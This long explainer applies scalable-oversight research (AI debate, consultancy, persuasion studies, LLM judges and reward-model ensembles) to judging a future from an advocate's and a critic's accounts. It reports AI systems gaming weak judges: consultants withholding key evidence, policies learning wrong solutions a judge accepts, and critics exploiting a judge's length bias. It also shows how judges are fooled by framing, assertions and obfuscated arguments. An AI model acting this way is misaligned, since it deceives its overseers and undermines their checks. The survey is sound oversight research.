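### Where the parallel breaks down

A wage arbitrator can look up inflation and the wages of similar workers before reading either claim, but an evaluator of an unfamiliar future may know only what the two accounts contain. An estimate formed after reading them isn't independent of them, because a vivid damning account will lower the estimate along with L. The evaluator could instead look at how similar projects turned out, or ask someone else to judge a short neutral summary. That works better for dams, which have a long record, than for a kind of society that has never existed.

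For a yes-or-no decision, an evaluator with an independent estimate may not need the nearer-account rule. Suppose the describers care only about whether the future passes a bar of 50 and can control their verdicts precisely. The advocate aims for a U of exactly 50, because a higher U would be less likely to be the verdict nearer to the estimate, and the critic aims for just below 50. The evaluator then approves the future if their own estimate is above 50 and rejects it if it is below, which they could have done without either verdict. The accounts can still provide useful facts, but the evaluator would have to use those facts in the estimate without being swayed by the rhetoric.

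The parties to a wage dispute can also settle, and much of the case for final-offer arbitration is that the threat of an all-or-nothing award encourages them to settle. Powers describes the best arbitration mechanism as the one people use least. An advocate and a critic usually have nothing to settle, because they aren't dividing anything, and the evaluator wants to hear both sides. They could agree on a revised project, such as a smaller dam that spares some of the villages, but the evaluator would still have to judge it.

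## Experiments with AI advocates and critics

An evaluator with no independent estimate has to rely on the two accounts. AI researchers have created this situation in experiments where language models argue before a judge who knows less than they do. In *debate*, two models defend opposite answers before one judge. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. Running a consultancy once for each answer gives one verdict after the case for an answer and another after the case against it. These two verdicts are the closest published measurement of U and L.

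### Debate and consultancy in 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The models that argued could read the whole story, but the judges saw only the arguments, in which a program marked the quotations that came from the text. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

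| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges chose wrongly in 22 percent of consultancies. In 74 percent of those cases, they had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted the passages that supported its answer and avoided the rest.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and letting another model pick the most convincing one. With a language model as judge, more persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts, while more persuasive debaters led to more accurate ones. Accuracy fell when the models could only argue, and it was highest when they could only give checked quotations.

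*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with four language models of different strengths as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. On the other tasks the benefit was small or absent. Judges that could read the text did better than judges that read only a debate about it.

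In another version, the consultant argued for the answer it considered right. It chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task, and the judge found it equally convincing when it was wrong. An evaluator who hears only a sincere advocate may therefore adopt the advocate's mistakes.

### What the combining rules would have decided

Khan and colleagues' results allow a rough test of the rules, with the right answer serving as the future under evaluation. U is the percentage of judges who choose that answer after hearing a consultant defend it, and L is the percentage who choose it after hearing a consultant attack it. These percentages of many judges stand in for one person's approval.

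Half the consultants defend the right answer, so accuracy in consultancy is the midpoint, (U + L)/2. For human judges this is 78, so U + L = 156. Since U can't exceed 100, L is at least 56. The analysis of mistakes gives an upper limit on L. Out of 100 consultancies, about 22 ended in a wrong choice, and at least 16 of those involved a consultant for the wrong answer. There were only about 50 such consultants, so they won at least a third of the time. L is therefore between 56 and 67, U is between 89 and 100, and the gap is between about 21 and 44 points.

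The same figures show how judges treated the wrong answer, because a judge who doesn't choose one answer chooses the other.

| Rule | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable account alone | 89–100% | 33–44% |
| Damning account alone | 56–67% | 0–11% |
| Both accounts | 56–67% | 0–11% |

A rule that defers whenever the two verdicts disagree accepts the same answers as the rule that requires approval under both accounts. It defers on 21 to 44 percent of questions, and 86 to 100 percent of the decisions it makes are right. Khan and colleagues got a similar result in debates by discarding verdicts in which the judge was less than 75 percent confident. This kept 65 percent of the questions, and 94 percent of the remaining verdicts were right.

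Every rule in the table accepts the right answer 56 percentage points more often than the wrong one. This is not a coincidence. If m is the accuracy in consultancy, the difference under the favorable account is

U − (100 − L) = U + L − 100 = 2m − 100,

and the other two rules give the same expression. With yes-or-no verdicts on two possible answers, choosing a rule only changes whether the mistakes are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. It can't make the verdicts themselves more informative. For the language-model judges, whose accuracy was 54 percent, the difference is only 8 points under any of the rules.

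The difference does change when one judge reads both sides. In debate, it was 76 points for humans (88% minus 12%) and 52 for language models. An evaluator with two separate verdicts should therefore probably also get one from someone who has read both accounts.

### Newer tests with mixed results

The models in those experiments are several generations old. Newer studies mostly agree that human judges do better with debate than with consultancy, but find smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

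Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested harder cases. They picked scientific and technical topics that few people know about, such as supersonic aircraft, and had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Among human judges, debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at about the level of guessing (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). The 16-point gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because guessing at random would have raised accuracy from 41 to 50 percent. If separate verdicts were only 48.8 percent accurate, as they were after consultancy, they would be useless under every rule in the table.

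Pooling people's votes after they read a debate, with more weight for confident votes, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate with one another before answering did not improve accuracy.

Debate had mixed effects on language models acting as judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be chance (p = 0.07), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they must give up something they already believe. That is encouraging for evaluating a dam, because evaluators usually lack information, but they may also have firm opinions about dams.

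*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives more specific conditions, based on code and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the two pairs where debate had no effect, judges checked much less on their own when there was a critic.

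Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. This suggests that an advocate and a critic who write separately don't need to answer each other. Experiments with *double consultancy*, in which one judge reads both sides' cases but the two sides don't interact, suggest the same. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that double consultancy was the strongest alternative to debate in an earlier study. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), interaction between the two sides usually helped, but double consultancy did best in one setting. In the same paper, having the two models work together to resolve their disagreement beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, and weak judges benefited most.

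### How far a one-sided case moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how many points a describer can add to somebody's approval of a policy, which quiz accuracy doesn't show. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation with an AI system raised agreement by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about 8. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI.

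If an AI critic could lower agreement as much as an AI advocate raised it, an ordinary policy would get a gap of about 28 points. That is nearly enough to trigger the 30-point gate in the earlier examples, even if nothing about the policy is uncertain. Equal strength is doubtful, though, because the human debaters picked the proposals they expected to argue for most persuasively.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Limiting the length of each account would therefore remove much of an AI describer's advantage over a human one.

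Checking the facts is just as important, because readers are poor at it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people hardly noticed when a larger share of a persuader's claims was false. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In the study's most persuasive conditions, 29.7 percent of the AI's claims were inaccurate. The study found some evidence that the inaccuracies were a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause, so forbidding them may not make the describers much less persuasive.

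When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An evaluator could therefore give each verdict again some weeks later and distrust whatever part of the gap between them has disappeared. Some of the gap may close only because the evaluator has forgotten the facts, so they should reread a list of the agreed facts before answering again.

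### Wording and language-model judges

When a language model stands in for the evaluator, its verdicts also depend on wording. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote descriptions without changing the facts, varying how vivid the story was, which values its narration favored and which period it covered. On average, the models' decisions flipped in 28.6 percent of cases. Simple remedies, including instructions in the prompt, made the problem worse.

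In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026), one-sided arguments similarly shifted models' answers to controversial yes-or-no questions toward the side the arguments supported, across different questions and ways of presenting the arguments.

Critics may sway a model judge more easily than advocates do. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied models that inspect AI agents' work and judge whether it succeeded. The researchers inserted a line claiming that the work had failed or succeeded. On four of five datasets, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did. If this carries over to accounts of futures, a model judge would set L too low by more than it set U too high, and a score that weights them equally would be too low.

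A flat assertion that a problem existed also moved the judges far more than a request to check for it, and an assertion from a supposed expert in the field moved them most. The ground rules could therefore require a critic to write "check whether the site lies on a fault" instead of "the site lies on a fault", at least until someone has checked.

### When every verdict reaches the end of the scale

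The two verdicts can still be useful when the describers are persuasive. Suppose a neutral account of a future would get a verdict of v, and each describer can move that verdict by s points, stopping at 0 or 100. The table shows L and U for three futures.

| Strength of the describers (s) | v = 45 | v = 55 | v = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 31 and 59 | 41 and 69 | 66 and 94 |
| 60 | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 | 20 and 100 |
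| 100 | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 |

When s is 14, the evaluator can still rank the futures by either verdict. When s is 60, every future with a neutral verdict between 40 and 60 gets the same pair of verdicts, so the verdicts stop distinguishing first between the futures that are hardest to judge. When s is 100, the pair carries no information. Requiring approval under both accounts then rejects every future, as does using the damning account alone. A gate defers on every future, and a weighted average gives them all the same score.

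Today's persuaders fall well short of this with human readers, whom they moved by an average of 14 points, though they had only 14 minutes and some people are easier to move than others. A trained critic can already do it when the judge is a weak model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. The same model also played a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Because the judge was biased toward long texts, the critiques kept getting longer in early runs, and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge's verdicts after reading the critiques were therefore close to zero for right and wrong solutions alike.

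Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this and made the critic useful. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. A word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a real but complicated flaw.

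### Flaws that nobody can find cheaply

An opponent can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, whatever the word limit. Suppose an engineer's argument that a dam will survive any flood has 1,000 steps, and one of them is wrong. The critic has good reasons to doubt the conclusion but can't tell which step fails. If the critic may choose one step for the judge to check, a random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. The hidden flaw leaves L too high. A critic could also use an obfuscated argument to attack a sound dam, and L would be too low because the advocate couldn't find the mistake.

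*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with finding conditions under which debate still gives sound results when such arguments occur. Roughly, in their *prover–estimator debate*, one debater (the prover) breaks a claim into steps, and the other (the estimator) gives each step a probability instead of having to find the faulty one. An estimator who thinks the dam has a 10 percent chance of surviving can give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.77 percent, because if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9977¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.10. To win, the prover would have to show that these estimates are wrong, which is hard if the prover can't identify the faulty step either.

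However, a correct argument can fail in the same way if it depends on 1,000 steps all being nearly certain. An honest debater therefore needs an argument that still holds if the probabilities are slightly wrong. That may be possible for the strength of a dam wall, but it's much less likely for a forecast of the valley's economy in eighty years, which depends on a long chain of guesses.

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on this kind of protocol, but the protocol supports only one of the case's four main claims, that a system which is good at debate will be mostly honest. The case also needs evidence that training has made the system good at debate, that it will stay honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some mistakes. A user who asks for thousands of research answers can tolerate a few bad ones, but errors can't average out when the user is approving a single irreversible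 future.

### Approval has no answer key

Nearly all the experiments with judges use questions that have a right answer, which lets researchers measure accuracy and made the calculation with 2m − 100 possible. Approval of a future can't be checked this way, because it depends partly on how much things like the six villages should count. If a debate brings two evaluators closer together, it may have informed them or just worn one of them down.

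Studies of opinion are closer to the problem, but they measure how much opinions change instead of how accurate they are. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) recorded models' beliefs about subjective questions and then had the models debate them. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. If that holds for accounts of futures, an AI critic would argue less persuasively against a future it favors, and L would be too high for those futures. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judges also favored whoever spoke second, so the order of reading seems to matter.

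No published study seems to have tested the combining rules on futures, but researchers could adapt Khan and colleagues' design to do so. One group would read only the favorable account of a project, another only the damning account, and another both. A last group would spend several days studying the full records and talking with people on every side, much as judges in the original experiments could sometimes read the whole text. The best rule would be the one whose decisions most often matched the last group's. That group's approval would show what an informed evaluator thinks, which is what the two verdicts are supposed to estimate, though it wouldn't be a right answer.

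## The same rules applied to groups of reward models

Researchers have tested rules closely similar to the combining rules in the training of language models. A *reward model* predicts how highly people would rate a response. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score well. Since the reward model is imperfect, the policy can learn to write bad responses that score high. Past some point, the predicted rating keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

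One remedy is to train an *ensemble* of several reward models and combine their scores. A response that exploits a flaw in one model may then get a low score from the others.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for k reward models with scores R₁ to Rₖ:

mean optimization: (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k,

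worst-case optimization: the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ,

uncertainty-weighted optimization: mean − λ × variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

For two verdicts, the mean is the midpoint, and the lowest score is the damning verdict if L is below U. The variance penalty quadruples when the gap doubles, while a penalty on the gap itself only doubles. With λ = 0.04, A loses 1 point for its gap of 10 and B loses about 30 for its gap of 55. An evaluator who rates futures from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100 needs a λ ten times as large to get the same ranking.

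Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight toward the low scores but pays for moving away from the original weights. The resulting score is

−β × log(average of e^(−R/β)),

where β sets the price. If shifting weight is very expensive, the adversary leaves the weights alone and the result is the mean. If it costs almost nothing, all the weight goes to the lowest score. The variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) approximates the formula and matches it exactly when the scores follow a normal distribution.

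The table applies the rules to the four futures, with λ = 0.04 and therefore β = 12.5.

| Future | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus variance | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| B | 67.5 | 40 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| C | 71 | 52 | 56.6 | 60.1 |
| D | 37.5 | 30 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

The variance rule gives B a score below its damning verdict of 40. As Hahami and colleagues point out for ensembles, no weighting of the scores could justify that. The exact formula also avoids a second defect, in which a higher favorable verdict can lower the score. If C's favorable verdict rises from 90 to 100, the formula raises its score from 60.1 to 60.4.

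With two verdicts, the exact formula's score is never more than β × log 2 above L, which is about 8.7 points here. Once the gap is wide, an advocate therefore gains almost nothing by exaggerating. The critic gains a lot by exaggerating, because at C's gap each further point taken off L lowers the score by about 0.95 points.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate much more than a distribution's mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent.

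### What happened under optimization

Asking people to rate thousands of responses is expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. This "gold" model labeled the training data for smaller reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds.

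The experiments optimize against the ensembles in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws up to 12,500 responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself over 3,000 steps, often with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

In best-of-n sampling, all three rules raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model, by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 percent when they were noisy. Taking the mean still led to over-optimization with noisy labels, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. A small drift penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered the quality of the responses.

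The table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher than a single reward model's, with noisy labels and λ = 0.5.

| Setting | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 44 million parameters | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million parameters | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |

The choice of rule hardly mattered in the first setting. In the second, taking the mean was no better than using one reward model. The results don't show which of the two cautious rules is better, because they differ by only about 1 point, much less than the standard deviation of 3.7 points.

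Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximized the mean, but to only about 1.2 times when disagreement carried a penalty. The likely reason, given in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), is that a policy that maximizes the mean soon finds responses that some models overrate and others don't.

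The same thing would probably happen to a planner who searches for futures with a high midpoint. The search would favor futures like B, whose advocates are unusually persuasive, so the winner would tend to have a wider gap than a typical proposal.

### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times and fine-tuned each version into five reward models. Some ensembles combined reward models from different pretraining runs, while others combined reward models from the same run that differed only in their fine-tuning.

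Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did better than ensembles that shared pretraining. On a summarization task with the largest reward models, the summary that a single reward model picked from 64 beat one from the original policy 85.3 percent of the time. Picking by an ensemble's mean score raised this to 87.3 percent with shared pretraining and 90.0 percent with separate pretraining.

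Diversity among the reward models mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. When the models were pretrained separately, taking the lowest score gave 88.3 percent, and taking the mean minus the standard deviation gave 89.5 percent. With only two verdicts, the mean minus the standard deviation equals L, because the standard deviation is half the gap. Cautious rules had a slight advantage only with the smallest reward models, where the lowest score gave 72.7 percent and the mean gave 72.1 percent.

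Penalizing disagreement also failed to stop over-optimization in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, pretrained separately, loosening the drift penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered a larger reward model's rating from −0.34 to −0.82 under the mean, and from −0.25 to −0.96 under the mean minus the standard deviation.

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the policies wrote. After they trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries got shorter and left out numbers. All the members gave these patterns high scores, so the ensemble did too. Members' scores tend to differ on borderline cases similar to their training data, but far from that data the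 members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average judgment of four language models from different families, including the policy itself. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment used only the average, so it doesn't show whether using the lowest score would have delayed the drop in accuracy.

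### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Three judges who give a dam 70, 75 and 80 may be about right, or they may all overrate it by about 30 because none of them knows about the geological fault. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, in general, disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between judges, while any error they share remains in full in the average.

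Extra judges therefore add less than their number suggests. If the errors of J judges have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, and even a thousand would be worth less than 2.

The damage also grows with the number of options. If the errors in the average score are normally distributed with variance v, the best-scoring of K options is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant offset. The table shows this limit for five judges whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

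| Number of options | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 points | 13 points |
| 64 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 12,500 | 19 points | 34 points |

This is probably tolerable for an evaluator who compares four dams. It is a bigger problem when an AI system generates thousands of plans and submits the one with the best verdicts, whichever rule combines them. If 12,500 plans are all bad and a critic misses the decisive flaw in 1 percent of them, about 125 will still get a good verdict under the damning account.

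To detect an error that all the judges share, the evaluator needs outside evidence about quality, and that evidence can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single outside reference is indistinguishable from a shared error. Two references solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. For the dam, the two references might be the record of similar dams and the approval of people who have studied the full files for several days.

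### Refusing to score unfamiliar responses

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) retested the two cautious rules with newer, larger models. Their ensembles had four members, and an 8-billion-parameter model served as the true reward. Over-optimization persisted under both rules.

The researchers trace this to responses unlike the reward model's training data. They checked whether each word or word fragment in a response was at all likely at that point, given the training data. A single reward model agreed with the gold model about which of two responses was better 75.9 percent of the time when the responses passed this test, but 58.1 percent of the time when they failed, which is not far above guessing.

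Their own method gives the lowest possible value to any step that fails the test and leaves the value of familiar steps unchanged. It achieved the highest true reward in their experiments. An evaluator could similarly accept verdicts only on kinds of projects that evaluators have previously judged well. That would work for dams and bridges, but it would rule out any future without precedent, including good ones.

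### One pessimistic view of the whole plan

Taking the lowest score for each response separately can be too cautious, because the lowest score may come from a different reward model each time. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) instead let an adversary choose one reward model from a range of plausible ones for the whole policy.

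Suppose one reward model scores two responses 80 and 40, and another scores them 40 and 80. Taking the lowest score for each response gives an average of 40. If the adversary must use the same model for both responses, the average is 60 whichever model it picks. Requiring a critic to describe one consistent course of events has the same purpose.

Zhang and colleagues also subtract the score that the same pessimistic reward model gives to a set of reference answers, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing a model that scores everything low. The damning account of the status quo served a similar purpose as a shifting baseline, but here the same reward model must score both options. If the policy outscores the reference under the least favorable reward model, it does so under all of them, which is the test in Bewley's order.

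### A guarantee for the lowest score

The strongest theoretical support for the lowest-score rule comes from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026). Direct preference optimization trains a policy on compared pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The paper's version, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

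Ignoring that correction, suppose three members give a response probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02. The system can draw responses from the first member and keep this one with probability 0.02/0.30, or about 7 percent. A response is likely to be drawn and kept only if every member gives it a high probability.

The theorem limits how far PEPO can fall short of any other policy. The limit shrinks as the number of compared pairs grows, and it depends on how well the data cover the responses that policy favors. For ordinary direct preference optimization, the corresponding limit depends on how well the data cover the responses of every possible policy, including terrible ones. The proof relies on the members learning from separate data. With enough members, at least one is very likely to underestimate the advantage of any given response, so the lowest estimate is unlikely to be too high.

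This result depends on several assumptions. The prompts and responses must form a finite list, with no learning from one to another. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their true rewards. If all the raters share a bias, the "true" reward in the theorem contains that bias.

The formula also requires many members. For 1,000 prompts with 10 possible responses each and a 5 percent chance of failure, it gives 51. In practice, Barla and colleagues found that two or three were enough for the models they examined most closely. Adding members made two of these models worse, because each member had less data to learn from.

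In those tests, the win rate of ordinary direct preference optimization against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and stayed high. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, PEPO's best win rate was 76.1 percent, compared with 70.7 and 69.7 percent for two other cautious methods. PEPO applied the lowest-probability rule to one word or word fragment at a time in these tests, which is faster than applying it to whole responses but isn't the procedure in the theorem.

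Barla and colleagues also suggest a form of deferral. If the system rejects many candidate responses in a row, its reward models probably disagree about the prompt, so it could answer "I do not know".

### Members that differ by chance and describers who differ by design

Taking the lowest score protects against a bad response only if at least one member scores it low. Suppose each of five members overrates a certain kind of bad response 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it in 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent, of cases. If a shared flaw also makes all five overrate the response in 10 percent of cases, the lowest score is too high at least 10 percent of the time, and adding members with the same flaw doesn't reduce that.

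Ensemble members differ because of random seeds or different data, not because they search for flaws. A critic searches one particular future for its worst flaw, which should make L more informative than the lower of two scores from similar reward models. But the critic also responds to the rule, while a reward model doesn't lower its score because the lowest score determines the decision. In the mathematics experiment, the trained critic pushed the judge's verdicts close to zero for both right and wrong solutions. The success of the lowest-score rule with ensembles is therefore weak evidence that it would work with describers who have a stake in the decision.

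The two verdicts come from one evaluator or from two similar ones, so they also share a source of error that the choice of describers doesn't remove. If a critic finds the fault under the dam 80 percent of the time, and the evaluator has a 70 percent chance of being able to understand why a fault matters, the warning works 56 percent of the time.

Using three critics who search independently and taking the lowest verdict raises this to only 69 percent if one evaluator reads all three accounts, because an evaluator who can't follow the geology will miss the point every time. The figure is 91 percent if three evaluators, each with an independent chance of understanding the geology, read one account each. The extra accounts would also lower L for good futures, so the evaluators would have to recalibrate the bar.
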